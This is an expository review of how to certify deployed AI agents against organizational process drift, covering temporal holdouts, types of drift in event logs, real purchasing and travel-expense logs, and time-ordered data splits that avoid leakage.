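# Temporal holdouts and process drift in certifying deployed agents

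## Testing an agent on an organization's past records

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by choosing actions and calling tools such as a database, a mailbox or a payment system. Organizations now commonly test an agent on records of work that people have already done before giving it part of their routine work. If the agent does well, someone may certify it, which means stating in writing that it meets a certain standard. But a result earned on last year's records may not hold next year, because suppliers come and go, managers rewrite rules, and staff find new shortcuts. Such change over time in how an organization handles its cases is called process drift. One response is a temporal holdout, in which the tester sets aside the most recent records, keeps them from whoever builds the agent, and uses them only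 for testing.

An agent that handles purchase invoices might compare a company's order for 100 drums of paint, the warehouse's goods receipt showing how many arrived, and the supplier's bill. Accountants call this three-way matching. If the documents agree, the agent posts the invoice for payment, and if they don't, it holds the invoice for a person. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test tasks for agents, includes a small version of this job with six invoices. The agent passes only if it posts exactly the invoices that match and reports exactly the discrepancies that exist. In a harder variant, a correction for rejected units changes a goods receipt during the task, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. This variant tests change within a single task, whereas a certificate has to hold up over months.

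### What a certificate covers

A certificate here is a documented claim, based on tests, that a deployment meets a stated standard within a stated scope and period. For the invoice agent, the claim might be that, until the end of June, it wrongly posts or wrongly holds at most 2 in 100 invoices under $10,000 from suppliers already on file. Network engineers also use the word for cryptographic certificates that establish identity, and *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for issuing these to AI agents.

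A deployment is one agent in one setting, which includes its model, instructions, tools, permissions and the process it works in. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) apply their version of a certificate to a deployment rather than to a vendor, product or model release. They do this because the same product poses quite different risks with credentials for the live system than with read-only access in a sealed test environment. They identify a deployment by its model version, the software around the model, its tools, credentials, hosting environment and accountable owner, and the time when this setup was in force. Their certificate lapses after a set period or upon a material change, whichever comes first.

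*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes the contents of a certificate in more detail. Its "Trust Certificate" lists what the agent may do and under which rules, the test scenarios, the result of each, a verdict, a date and a cryptographic signature. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved, one that passes 80% to 95% needs human sign-off, and anything lower stays out of production. The signature ties the certificate to one exact combination of code, model version and formal rulebook, so changing any of them cancels the certificate. The certificate also expires with age. These are design requirements; the paper's pilot study compared ways of writing test scenarios and did not test whether such certificates predict anything.

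There is also evidence that a model's score does not carry over from one setup to another, though it is more mixed than one might expect. Engineers call the software around a model its harness: it selects what the model gets to read, runs its tool calls and determines when it stops. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected public results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, Claude Code. That gap is about twice the spread between six leading models in the standard harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) points the other way. Its authors ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, and the harness accounted for 0.3% of the variance in success, against 2.7% for the model. (It did matter for cost. One model,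 Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.)

How much the choice of harness matters probably depends on the work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. The coefficient ranges from 0.151 on a benchmark of web tasks, with a very wide margin of uncertainty, to 0.852 on another benchmark. Of these results, the closest to office work is from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). On 15 retail customer-service tasks, switching the harness alone changed one model's average reward by up to 0.267, but chance variation between single trials was 0.133, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller.

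The case for certifying deployments holds even if the harness effect is small, because permissions and processes would differ between deployments even if accuracy were identical. The same mistake can do much more harm when an invoice agent may release money than when it may only draft a posting. The right answer also differs between a company that pays without a goods receipt and one that requires a receipt. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns systems of several agents, concludes that an organization can reuse its test procedure for a new deployment but has to run it again rather than carry over the old results.

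### The event log

The past records come from the software in which the company does its purchasing. An event log is a time-stamped record of the steps in each case of a process, and a case is one run of the process from start to end, here one line of a purchase order. A five-line log, with invented data, looks like this:

| Case | Activity | Time | User | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4501-1 | Create order line | 3 March, 09:12 | Buyer 7 | $8,000 |
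| 4502-1 | Create order line | 3 March, 10:40 | Buyer 7 | $30,000 |
| 4501-1 | Record goods receipt | 9 March, 14:05 | Warehouse 2 | $8,000 |
| 4501-1 | Record invoice | 11 March, 08:30 | Clerk 3 | $8,000 |
| 4501-1 | Clear invoice | 25 March, 16:00 | Clerk 3 | $8,000 |

Each row is an event. A trace is the ordered events of one case, so case 4501-1 has a trace of four events: create order line, record goods receipt, record invoice, clear invoice. Case 4502-1 has only begun. Wil van der Aalst writes in *Process Mining* that most tools for analysing such logs require only the case, the activity and the time. For testing an agent, the optional columns matter at least as much, since an agent can't judge an invoice without the amount. Van der Aalst also warns against blindly trusting the order of events. In one widely used hospital log, 85% of events have the same timestamp as the event before,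 because many entries have only a date.

ICPM's *BPI Challenge 2019* (2019), a contest at a process mining conference, used a real purchasing log of 2018 orders from a multinational paints and coatings company. The log has 1,595,923 events across 251,734 order lines, each treated as a separate case. The right way to handle an invoice depends on the order line. For some lines, the goods must arrive before the invoice. For others, the invoice may come early, but the system blocks it until the goods arrive. Some lines need no goods receipt, and consignment stock has no invoice in this process. An order line for rent can have twelve receipts and twelve invoices, one pair for each month. The log leaves out the approval steps, so nobody could use it to test whether an agent seeks approval when it should.

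### When a past result predicts a future one

X is everything the agent can see when it has to act (the invoice, the order, the receipt, the supplier's history), and Y is the correct action, such as pay or hold. In a held-out test, the tester takes past cases that were not used to build the agent, shows the agent each case up to the decision, and counts its errors. For example, the agent might choose wrongly in 17 cases out of 1,000.

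The 1.7% estimates the agent's error rate on cases from P_past(X, Y), the probability distribution behind the old records. The company wants to know the error rate on future cases, which come from P_future(X, Y). The two rates are sure to agree only if the distributions are the same. Testing on 100,000 old cases instead of 1,000 would measure the error rate on old cases more precisely, but it would not help show how far that rate is from the future one. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) observe in *Drift Happens* that machine learning routinely assumes the distributions are the same, that this rarely holds in practice, and that a model can do well on held-out data from its own period and still fail on later data.

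To see what can go wrong, split the distribution into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of invoice appears, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each action is to be correct for an invoice with given details.

An input change (covariate shift) is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of invoices for goods and 8% of invoices for services, and the old records are 90% goods. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. If the company then outsources its cleaning and transport and services rise to half of all invoices, the rate becomes 4.5%, even though neither the agent nor any rule has changed. This is the mildest of the possible problems, because a tester who kept separate error rates for goods and services can recompute the overall rate, provided that the new invoices resemble ones in the old records.

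An outcome change (label shift) is a change in P(Y), the mix of correct answers. Suppose a supplier installs new billing software that charges freight twice, and the share of invoices the agent should hold rises from 4% to 12%. If the agent wrongly holds 1% of good invoices and wrongly pays 10% of bad ones, its total error rate rises only from about 1.4% to 2.1%, but wrong payments triple, from 0.4% of all invoices to 1.2%. P(Y) follows from P(X) and P(Y|X), so it can change only if at least one of them does. As Holzinger and Colletti note, the types of shift often occur together.

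A concept change, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same invoice now calls for a different action. Suppose a company required a manager's review for invoices above $50,000 and then lowered the threshold to $25,000. An agent should have paid a flawless $30,000 invoice under the old rule but should now send it to a manager. Reweighting old results cannot correct for this change. Worse, the old records contain the old answers, so a test on them marks an agent that follows the old rule as correct and an up-to-date agent as wrong.

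Whether a change is input drift or concept drift depends partly on what X includes. If the agent looks up the current policy before each decision, the policy is one of its inputs, so a new threshold changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). That is a good reason to build agents this way, but the old test is still insufficient because nobody has yet seen how the agent behaves when the threshold is $25,000.

### Where the change comes from

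Most obviously, the process itself changes: the company alters its rules, suppliers or software, in ways that the next section describes.

The agent's own parts change as well. A vendor updates the model, an administrator adds a tool or widens a permission, or a database starts to deliver dates in another format. The invoices may be unchanged, but the agent in use is no longer the one that was tested. Hsu and colleagues point out that a deployment can outgrow its limits this way without anyone at the institution deciding that it should. Parts can also become outdated because nobody changes them, as would an instruction that still gives the $50,000 threshold. Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, constructed 60 failures to test a system that diagnoses faults in agents, and 24 of them came from outdated written procedures or knowledge bases. They chose that share, so it doesn't show how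 common such failures are. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, add that the agent's memory can accumulate assumptions that are no longer true.

The agent also changes the process. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Event Logs to Governed Action* that once agents make recommendations, workers and business partners adapt to them, so later event logs come from a different distribution than earlier ones. Suppliers might notice that small overcharges go through. Warehouse staff might count less carefully because they expect the agent to catch errors. They present this as an argument in a research agenda and have not measured it, but it is hard to see why it would be false. A log that ends before the agent starts work cannot contain this effect, however recent the log is.

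### How much research deals with validity over time

Little research tests agents on an organization's past records, according to the one systematic count available. Mirto and colleagues surveyed research published between January 2019 and March 2026 on how to validate agents and similar autonomous systems. They searched five databases and found 4,767 distinct records. One reviewer cut these to 506 candidates, added 49 found by following citations and by less formal routes, assessed the full texts and kept 262 papers. To qualify, a paper had to be mainly about testing, monitoring or otherwise assuring a system, and the system had to act over several steps.

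Each paper was then assigned one main topic. Of the 262 papers, 105 were mainly about behavior (roughly, whether the agent does its task competently), 61 about safety, 47 about systems of several agents, and 35 about regulation. Only 14, or 5.3%, were mainly about whether evidence about a system stays valid over time. A second reviewer labelled all the papers independently and agreed on 226 of them, for a kappa of 0.812 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1).

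That agreement concerns only the labels. One person selected the papers and nobody double-checked even a sample of the rejected ones, so, as the survey acknowledges, there is no way to estimate how far that selection skewed the result. Some of the search terms came from the survey's own list of topics, half of the records came from a single engineering database, and the survey did not assess the quality of any study. The count of 14 also changes with the method. It is 10 under the second reviewer's labels, 15 after the reviewers settled their disagreements, and 6 out of 152 without the papers found only in that engineering database. Validity over time ranks last in every recount, though it ties with regulation in one.

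The share fell from 7 of 53 papers before 2025 to 7 of 209 from 2025 on, because work on the subject continued while papers measuring what agents can do multiplied. The category is broader than process drift, since it includes the ageing of benchmarks and the build-up of agents' memories, and papers filed under other topics may also discuss time briefly. Eight of the 14 papers contribute assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking a claim to its evidence, and five contribute methods for monitoring and updating models in use. Mirto and colleagues could not find a worked-out rule for when a change in an agent's tools, memory or workflow invalidates earlier evidence and requires new testing.

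## How organizational processes change

A change in a process can make an agent's test result unreliable, depending on how fast the change arrives and which part of the work it affects. Researchers in process mining, the analysis of event logs, usually classify process drift by how a new version of a process replaces the old one. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (Sato, de Freitas and colleagues, 2021) describes four types: sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring.

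### The four shapes

In a sudden drift, the new version replaces the old one all at once. Suppose a company pays invoices for services without proof of the work until 30 June, and from 1 July it requires a signed confirmation. An agent trained on earlier records would keep paying unconfirmed invoices. Its errors would jump on that known date, making them easy to explain. Sato and colleagues write that unfinished cases should move to the new process, so the record of an invoice that arrived in June and is still open in July can mix steps from both versions. The artificial logs that researchers use to test drift detection methods do not always include such mixed cases.

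In a gradual drift, both versions run side by side for a while and the share of the new one grows. The company might make new suppliers bill through an online portal, while existing suppliers go on emailing PDFs until their contracts come up for renewal. If s is the share of invoices that come through the portal, the agent's overall error rate is

(1 − s) · e_old + s · e_new

An agent that errs on 2% of emailed invoices and 20% of portal invoices has an overall error rate of 6.5% when a quarter of invoices come through the portal, and 11% when half do. In one common model, the share of emailed invoices shrinks exponentially, as e^(−λt), so the overall error rate climbs fastest at the start. The gradual rise in the average is a bit misleading, because the agent errs on 20% of portal invoices from the first day.

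Incremental drift consists of many small changes. Over a year the company might add a project code to its orders, then require a second signature for software, then reduce the price difference it tolerates. If each month's change adds 0.3 percentage points to an error rate that starts at 1.7%, the rate reaches 5.3% after a year. But someone who checks 300 invoices a month would see chance swings of about 0.7 points, so no single month's increase would look alarming.

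In recurring drift, a process returns to an earlier version. Accountants might hold certain invoices in December to book them in the right year, then resume normal processing in January. An agent trained on records from February to October would have no examples of the December practice. One trained mostly on December records would hold too many invoices in January.

Researchers do not all define the types of drift in the same way. Sato and colleagues treat an incremental drift as a series of small changes, each of which may be sudden or gradual. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) treats it as one continuous change with no distinct before and after. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) uses "gradual" for a slow change that starts in specific contexts and spreads. The label also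 depends on the timescale, since a changeover that takes two weeks looks sudden in yearly figures and gradual in daily ones.

### What can change

Most methods for detecting process drift look for changes in the order of steps. For example, a company that used to check a supplier's bank details after posting an invoice might start checking them before. An agent that learned the old order would still post the invoice first, which causes harm only if the invoice has a fraudulent account number.

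The timing of a process can change while the order of its steps stays the same. If the warehouse starts scanning deliveries on arrival, goods receipts appear within hours instead of days, and an agent that learned to wait three days before reporting a missing receipt now waits longer than necessary. *A Framework for Explainable Concept Drift Detection in Process Mining* (2021) found a change of this kind in week 28 of a log of loan applications and linked it to staff workload. Established detection methods that use only the order of steps could not serve as a comparison because they do not cover changes in timing.

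People and roles change too. When a reorganization moves approvals to another department, an agent with the old routing keeps sending invoices to people who no longer approve them. The data attached to a case can also change, for example when suppliers stop printing the order number that the agent uses to find the order.

A change in the mix of cases can affect an agent even if the company handles each kind of case as before, as in the earlier example of a company that starts to buy more services. Machine learning researchers often call such a change in inputs "virtual drift" and reserve "real drift" for concept drift. The names are misleading, since virtual drift can also cause errors. It is easier to detect than concept drift because nobody has to work out the correct answers first.

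### Rules, software, shocks and seasons

Many changes come from outside the organization. *CONDA-PM* (Elkhawaga, Abuelkheir and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on process drift, lists business rules, legal regulations and markets among the external causes. *Detecting and Explaining Drifts in Yearly Grant Applications* (2018) uses a log of grant applications in which the process changes every year because the regulations change.

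New software can change what a case is. Eindhoven University of Technology's *BPI Challenge 2017* (2017) is a log of loan applications from a company that had supplied an earlier log. Between the two logs, the company changed its system so that one application could have several offers. An agent trained on the earlier log would have had no examples of keeping several offers apart.

Shocks are harder to plan for. *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (Lu, Chen and Poon, 2021) gives the COVID-19 outbreak as an example of an unexpected cause of drift. During a shortage, a company might break its normal rules and pay suppliers in advance to secure deliveries. If the exception is brief, it may be missing from the test set. Sato and colleagues note that process mining techniques typically filter out short-lived changes as outliers. A log cleaned this way could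 lack the weeks in which an agent would do worst.

Knowing the cause does not settle the shape. Yeshchenko, Di Ciccio and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Drift Detection for Event Sequence Data of Business Processes*, illustrate this with a hospital's treatment of sepsis. One new guideline could merge two triage steps, and the second step would vanish from the log at once. Another could tell doctors to consider intensive care for less critical patients, and practice would shift gradually. (The hospital's log is real, but these causes are hypothetical.)

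### Changes that nobody notices or decides

Pentland, Vaast and Ryan Wolf (2020), in *Theorizing Process Dynamics with Directed Graphs*, give a reason to doubt that a certifier can learn enough about changes by asking the staff. They studied electronic record-keeping at four dermatology clinics in 2016 and 2017, covering more than 57,000 patient visits with an average of 133 time-stamped events each. For each clinic and day, they counted how often each of 300 kinds of event occurred and how often one kind directly followed another. They then compared days by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two days have the same proportions of events and close to 0 when they have little in common.

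The pattern barely changed for months at a time, but it shifted abruptly in all four clinics on four dates: 7 June 2016, 1 September 2016, 15 April 2017 and 1 September 2017. Neither the medical staff nor the analysts who looked after the record system had noticed any change, and finding the causes took some investigation. The June 2016 shift was permanent and came from new hospital controls on access to psychiatric data, which dermatologists rarely need. The September shifts came at the start of flu season, when staff began to ask every patient about vaccination, and the April shift came at its end, when the process returned to its earlier form. There is limited evidence that this seasonal pattern recurs, because the two years of data contain only one complete flu season and Pentland and colleagues report no matching shift in April 2016.

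Somebody had decided on each of these changes, even if the clinics' staff didn't know about them. Research on invoices offers better evidence of change without a decision. *The (N)Ever-Changing World* tested two theories of organizational routines on invoice processing in four organizations. One theory predicts a few stable patterns of action, with exceptions that come from unusual invoices. The other predicts many patterns that keep changing. The data fit the second theory better. Invoice processing followed hundreds of patterns, which changed significantly within five months without any apparent outside intervention. The changes did not seem to reflect learning or better performance. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman et al., 2016) describes the general idea behind such work, that routines have internal dynamics that contribute to both stability and change.

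Hillison (2009), in *Digitally-Enabled Organizational Routines at the Organization-Environment Boundary*, applied the same kind of test to 2,000 invoices that a Norwegian construction company handled between June 2005 and May 2006. The test treats handling an invoice as a chain of actions in which the next action depends only on the current one. Hillison counted how often each action followed each of the others, and compared the first half of the year with the second. The test statistic was 2,664 for data entry and 5,727 for approval, whereas it would have been around 255 and 399 if nothing had changed. The routine therefore almost certainly changed, although the statistic does not measure how much the change mattered.

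It is less clear that nobody caused the change. When Hillison split the year into quarters, data entry was similar in the two quarters before New Year, and again in the two after it. Construction is seasonal work, and one year of invoices can't separate a seasonal pattern from a lasting drift. The two studies also differ on the role of the invoices themselves. *The (N)Ever-Changing World* found no association between atypical patterns and outside factors such as large invoices from unusual vendors, but found one with factors such as the participants' experience. At the Norwegian company, clerks handled the smallest invoices differently from the rest, and common vendors differently from uncommon ones. Both findings can be true, because a group of invoices can have its own typical pattern, but they still leave some doubt about how much of the change came from within.

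Much of this drift may be harmless for an agent. The actions in Hillison's log include entering the due date, the currency and the amount, and an agent that enters them in the sequence used last year makes no error. Other informal changes are more serious. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) summarizes a model by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, in which people under pressure to be efficient make adaptations that each work locally but together move a system toward unacceptable operation. For example, clerks might skip the goods receipt for one trusted supplier in a busy week, then for several, then as a habit. An agent trained on the resulting records would learn the shortcut, and a test on the same records would count it as correct.

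### Travel expenses at a Dutch university

ICPM's *BPI Challenge* (2020) provides a real case in which the approval route changed. Its five logs from Eindhoven University of Technology cover travel permits, domestic and international expense claims, prepaid travel costs, and requests for payment unrelated to travel. The records are from 2017, a pilot year, and 2018.

Lu and colleagues searched each log forwards for the point where new sequences of steps appeared, and backwards for the point where old ones disappeared. In four of the five logs, the old behavior ended on 22 December 2017 and the new behavior began on 6 January 2018. In the fifth, which covered prepaid travel costs, the dates were 19 December and 7 January. Few events were recorded in between (only 72 in the log of domestic claims), presumably because of the Christmas holiday.

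Before the change, an employee's claim could go to a "pre-approver" or to a supervisor. Afterwards it went first to the administration and then to the supervisor or the budget owner. In ICPM's more detailed description of the 2018 route, the travel administration checks the claim, the budget owner approves it, and then the supervisor approves it. If the budget owner and the supervisor are the same person, there is a single approval step. Some claims also need the director's approval. If anyone rejects the claim, the employee can resubmit it or drop it.

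Neither source trained an agent on these logs, but an agent that had learned the route from 2017 records would probably send new claims in January 2018 straight to a pre-approver or supervisor. If the software enforced the new route, it would block the step and the agent would be stuck. If the software allowed the step, a supervisor might approve claims that nobody in the travel administration had seen. The error would affect nearly every claim, including the simple ones, but a test on unseen claims from 2017 would not detect it. Some of what the agent had learned, such as how to add up receipts, would still be useful.

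The population changed at the same time as the process. The 2017 records come from two departments and the 2018 records from the whole university. In the log of domestic claims, the change falls after about 9,900 of 56,437 events, so 2017, the pilot year, makes up less than a fifth of the data. If an agent trained on 2017 did badly in 2018, the cause could be the new route, the unfamiliar departments, or both. A tester could separate the two by first scoring the agent on 2018 claims from the original departments, if the anonymized records allow it. According to ICPM, the process also "changed slightly on several occasions" during 2017, but Lu and colleagues' method detected only the change at the turn of the year.

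### When only the decision rule changes

*An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) uses the term decision drift for changes that affect the decisions in a process. A company can add a new decision, add a branch to an existing one, take new data into account, or alter the values in a rule. The last kind is easy to miss because the steps stay the same, so a diagram of the process would not change. In the paper's example, a lender gives loan applications up to 80,000 a normal check and larger ones an extensive check, until a regulation lowers the threshold to 50,000.

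Suppose the new threshold raises the share of applications that need extensive checks from 30% to 40%. An agent that still follows the old rule chooses correctly in 90% of cases. The other 10% are the loans between 50,000 and 80,000, for which it skips the extensive check, so it misses a quarter of the extensive checks now required.

Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma look for three signs of decision drift: a rule learned from earlier cases predicts recent decisions less well, the share of cases taking each branch shifts, or the data values change. A shift in the branches doesn't by itself show that the rule has changed, because extensive checks would also become more common if customers asked for larger loans under the old rule, and the agent would still be right. Monitoring the incoming applications is not enough either. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports from simulated data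 that a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs can lower accuracy while the inputs look the same. The method that located the change in the travel logs would also miss the new loan threshold, since it can't detect a change that affects only how often cases take each branch.

### How often real processes drift

There does not seem to be a good estimate of how common each of the four shapes of drift is. Sato and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on drift in process mining and found no shared datasets, metrics or evaluation protocol, which makes it hard to combine the results into a rate. Yeshchenko and colleagues found all four shapes in real logs, which shows that each occurs but not how often.

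Much of the evidence on detection comes from artificial data. Lu and colleagues tested their method on 4,148 artificial logs, made from 68 originals with a sudden change after every 10% of the cases. Their real data were the five travel logs. These come from one university and changed at the same time, apparently for the same reason, so they are closer to one observation than to five.

Public logs are a weak sample in other ways too. Researchers often choose a log because they already know that the process changed, as with the yearly grant applications and the university's pilot year. This would make drift look more common than it is. But many logs are too short to reveal some kinds of drift. A one-year log, for example, can't show whether December's changes recur every year. Anonymization hides other changes. The travel logs give only the role of the person who carried out each step, so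 a new supervisor with different habits would be invisible. The amounts are also inexact, which would make a small change in a spending threshold harder to detect.

A certifier would learn more from how often the correct action changes for the cases an agent handles than from even a reliable count of drifts, which would include reordered data entry along with new approval rules. An organization could estimate this frequency from several years of its own logs and its dated policies, and its estimate would probably be a better guide than any figure from public data.

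## Splitting records at random and by time

A tester who uses an organization's own log must decide which records to use to build the agent and which to keep for the test. Training here means any use of past records to build the agent, such as adjusting a model's weights, choosing examples for its instructions or writing rules based on what clerks did. No split can remove what the underlying language model learned in pretraining. Most methods for splitting logs come from predictive process monitoring, a field that forecasts the next step, the outcome or the remaining time of running cases. Its models are usually simpler than today's agents, but they learn from the same kind of log, so the same splitting mistakes inflate the scores of both.

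### Random splits

The simplest procedure ignores which case each event belongs to. The tester draws 80% of the events in the log at random for training and tests on the other 20%. Events from one case then often land on both sides, which happens to 59% of cases with four events and 93% of cases with twelve. If an agent trained on the event that cleared an invoice, asking it whether to pay that invoice mostly tests its memory. The effect can be large. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, reports that a sepsis model's score fell from 0.887 to 0.740, where 0.5 is chance, when each patient's hourly records were kept on one side of the split.

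A random split by case avoids this problem. The tester draws 80% of the case numbers and keeps all the events of each case together. Sometimes a case is too small a unit. In the paint company's log, each order line is a separate case, so a split by case could separate two lines of the same order. The tester would do better to draw whole orders.

Stritzel, Hühnerbein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reproducibility in Predictive Process Mining*, recommend a random split by case to show that a model can learn the sequences of a process. This split is a poor test of how an agent handles change because it ignores dates. An agent can be trained on a case from December and then tested on one from the previous March.

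### A single cut in time

For a time-ordered split, the tester sorts the cases by start time, trains on the first 80% and tests on the last 20%. Verenich, Dumas and colleagues (2018), in *Survey and cross-benchmark comparison of remaining time prediction methods*, split 16 logs this way to imitate a model that learns from past cases and then handles new ones. *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (2025) instead makes the cut where 80% of the log's time span has passed. If the caseload is growing, the last 20% of the time span contains more than 20% of the cases.

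When records are split by time, the same supplier can appear in both the training and test records. Hendel split several datasets this way, with the earliest 80% of records before the cut, and found that 95% of hard drives and 75% of mortgage loans had records on both sides. Whether this overlap matters depends on what the certificate covers. The certificate in the first section covered only suppliers already on file, so the agent may learn from their earlier invoices. If it also covered new suppliers, the tester would need a separate result for suppliers that do not appear in the training records.

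### Cases that run across the cut

Some cases start before the cut and end after it. Verenich and colleagues write that these cases should strictly be in neither set, but they kept them to avoid losing too much data, so some of their training events happened after the test period began. Teinemaa and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring*, discarded such events and kept the earlier part of each case. This only partly solves the problem, because the final outcome of a shortened case, such as whether a loan was granted, may come from the test period if the training data still include it.

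The stricter solution is to train only on cases that had ended before the cut, as Weytjens and De Weerdt (2021) proposed in *Creating Unbiased Public Benchmark Datasets with Data Leakage Prevention*. Yuan, Grigori and van der Aa (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Business Process Executions with Neural Temporal Point Processes*, use a version with these steps:

1. Delete duplicate events and the longest 5% of cases.
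2. Find the duration of the longest remaining case, and drop every case that starts less than that long before the log ends.
3. Put the latest 20% of the remaining cases, by start time, in the test set.
4. Train only on cases that ended before the first test case started.

The original method used a fixed maximum duration instead of the 5% rule. Both versions discard a lot of data. Suppose the log covers one calendar year and the longest remaining case takes 60 days. Step 2 removes every case that starts after 1 November. The test cases then start between early September and 1 November, and the training cases are those that had ended by early September. If a rule changed on 1 November, almost no cases that started under the new rule would remain. Yuan and colleagues lost 3,274 cases to step 2 across their logs. They skipped the step for one log because so many cases arrived near the end that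 too few would have remained for training.

Step 2 makes sense for predicting how long a case will take, since nobody knows the answer until the case ends. But an invoice agent makes many decisions whose correct answer is known much earlier. For example, whether an invoice matched its goods receipt on 12 December does not depend on when the supplier gets paid. A tester can therefore keep recent unfinished cases and leave out only the decisions still open to dispute.

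When an agent is deployed, it takes over cases that people have partly finished, as well as new ones. *How Will My Business Process Unfold?* includes such partly finished cases in the test set. *Exploring LLM Features in Predictive Process Monitoring for Small-Scale Event-Logs* (2026) tests only on them. It cuts off the log at the earliest moment when 80% of cases are complete, trains on the completed cases, and gives the model only the events up to that moment in the unfinished ones.

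### Ordering by start or by completion

Research logs often contain only finished cases, so a test set taken from the end of the log can have too many short ones. Suppose half of all invoices take 10 days and half take 50, and the tester uses the cases that started in the last 60 days of the log as the test set. It will include quick invoices from the first 50 of those days but slow ones from only the first 10, so quick invoices will make up 83% of the test set instead of 50%. This probably makes the agent look better than it is, since an invoice often takes long because a receipt is missing or someone disputes the price.

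*Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a dataset of 42,112 clinical trials. The dataset included only trials that had ended, so those that began recently were all short. Short trials also tend to have fewer participants. Hêche and colleagues switched to sorting the trials by completion date, which made the training and test sets more alike.

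Sorting by completion restores the balance in the invoice example, because half of the invoices that end in the last 60 days are slow. But some of the slow ones began up to 50 days before the cut, so their first steps belong to the training period. A tester who wants to know how the agent handles later work should score only the decisions made after the cut. The training set also lacks the slow invoices that started in the 50 days before the cut, because they had not ended by then, so the agent learns about recent practice from the easy cases. A strict cut has the same effect, since it also keeps only finished cases for training.

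### Cuts that move forward

A single cut tests the agent on only one period, which may be unusual. With repeated cuts, the tester trains the agent on cases completed by a first cut date and tests it on the following month. The tester then moves the cut forward a month, rebuilds the agent with the added data, and tests it on the next month, repeating this until the end of the log. *Adaptive-Sensorless Monitoring of Shipping Containers* (2025) uses 16 such cuts on sensor readings from shipping containers. Its training data for each cut includes only readings from journey legs that had ended before that cut.

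The training set can keep growing, or it can drop its oldest month each time. Old data can make predictions worse when the process has changed. In *Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs*, Käppel, Jablonski and Schönig (2021) trained models to predict the next step in five logs. On one log, removing the oldest 20% of the training cases raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.64, while removing cases at random generally left results similar or slightly worse. They suspect that the processes had evolved, but they did not check.

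The time between training and test data should also be similar to the time between training and use. Hendel advises taking test data from as long after the training data as the model will be in service. If an organization rebuilds its agent every six months, a test on only the first month after the training cutoff is too easy, and the tester should also include cases from the fifth and sixth months.

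### How later information gets into training

Leakage occurs when an agent is built using information that it would not have in use. A random split leaks later versions of the process. If a company introduces a new approval step in November, a random split puts most of the November cases in the training set, so the agent has learned the step before the tester scores it on the rest. Käppel and colleagues point out that a time-ordered split can leave one version of a process entirely in the test set. This makes it hard to judge how well a method learns, but an organization faces the same situation whenever a rule changes.

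People can also leak later information into a test. A tester can retrain a model on only the data available in March, but an employee who writes the agent's instructions in December already knows about November's rule. Repeated cuts are therefore less realistic for agents that rely on handwritten instructions, unless the tester uses the instructions and policies that existed at each date.

Leakage through features computed over the whole log is easier to overlook. An agent might see, next to each invoice, the share of the supplier's invoices that led to a dispute. If the tester computes this share over the full year, an invoice from March carries information about disputes in September. Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) prevent this in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, where they predict which students will fail a course. For a prediction on day 14, they delete everything after day 14 from every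 data source before joining the sources and computing totals. They also record the newest timestamp behind each group of features and stop the run if it is later than the prediction date. For invoices, the cutoff should be the date of each decision, not the date of the split, because a March invoice in the training set should not carry information about September's disputes either.

Timestamps do not always establish what information was available at a given moment. The students' data include the time each assignment was handed in but not when the grade came out, so Lê and colleagues had to assume that the grade was visible at once. A supplier file marked "blocked" without a date causes the same problem. Käppel and colleagues collected the names of all steps and employees from the full log before splitting it, so that their models could represent names that appear only later. The list reveals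 little about the right answers, but an agent in use would not have had it.

A feature can also be wrong near the end of the log without using any later information. Teinemaa and colleagues give their models the number of open cases at each moment, which an organization would know at the time. But in a log of only finished cases, this number falls toward the end because the unfinished cases are missing. To reduce this drop, *Predicting Process-Level Behavior* (2026), which forecasts the number of open cases, cuts off part of the end of real logs before splitting them.

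A feature can leak the outcome to a model even when the records are split correctly. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, simulated 40 patients with three measurements each and kept each patient's measurements on one side of the split. A model scored 0.54, close to guessing. Korkmaz then added each patient's average outcome across all three measurements as a feature, and the score rose to 0.92 with the same split.

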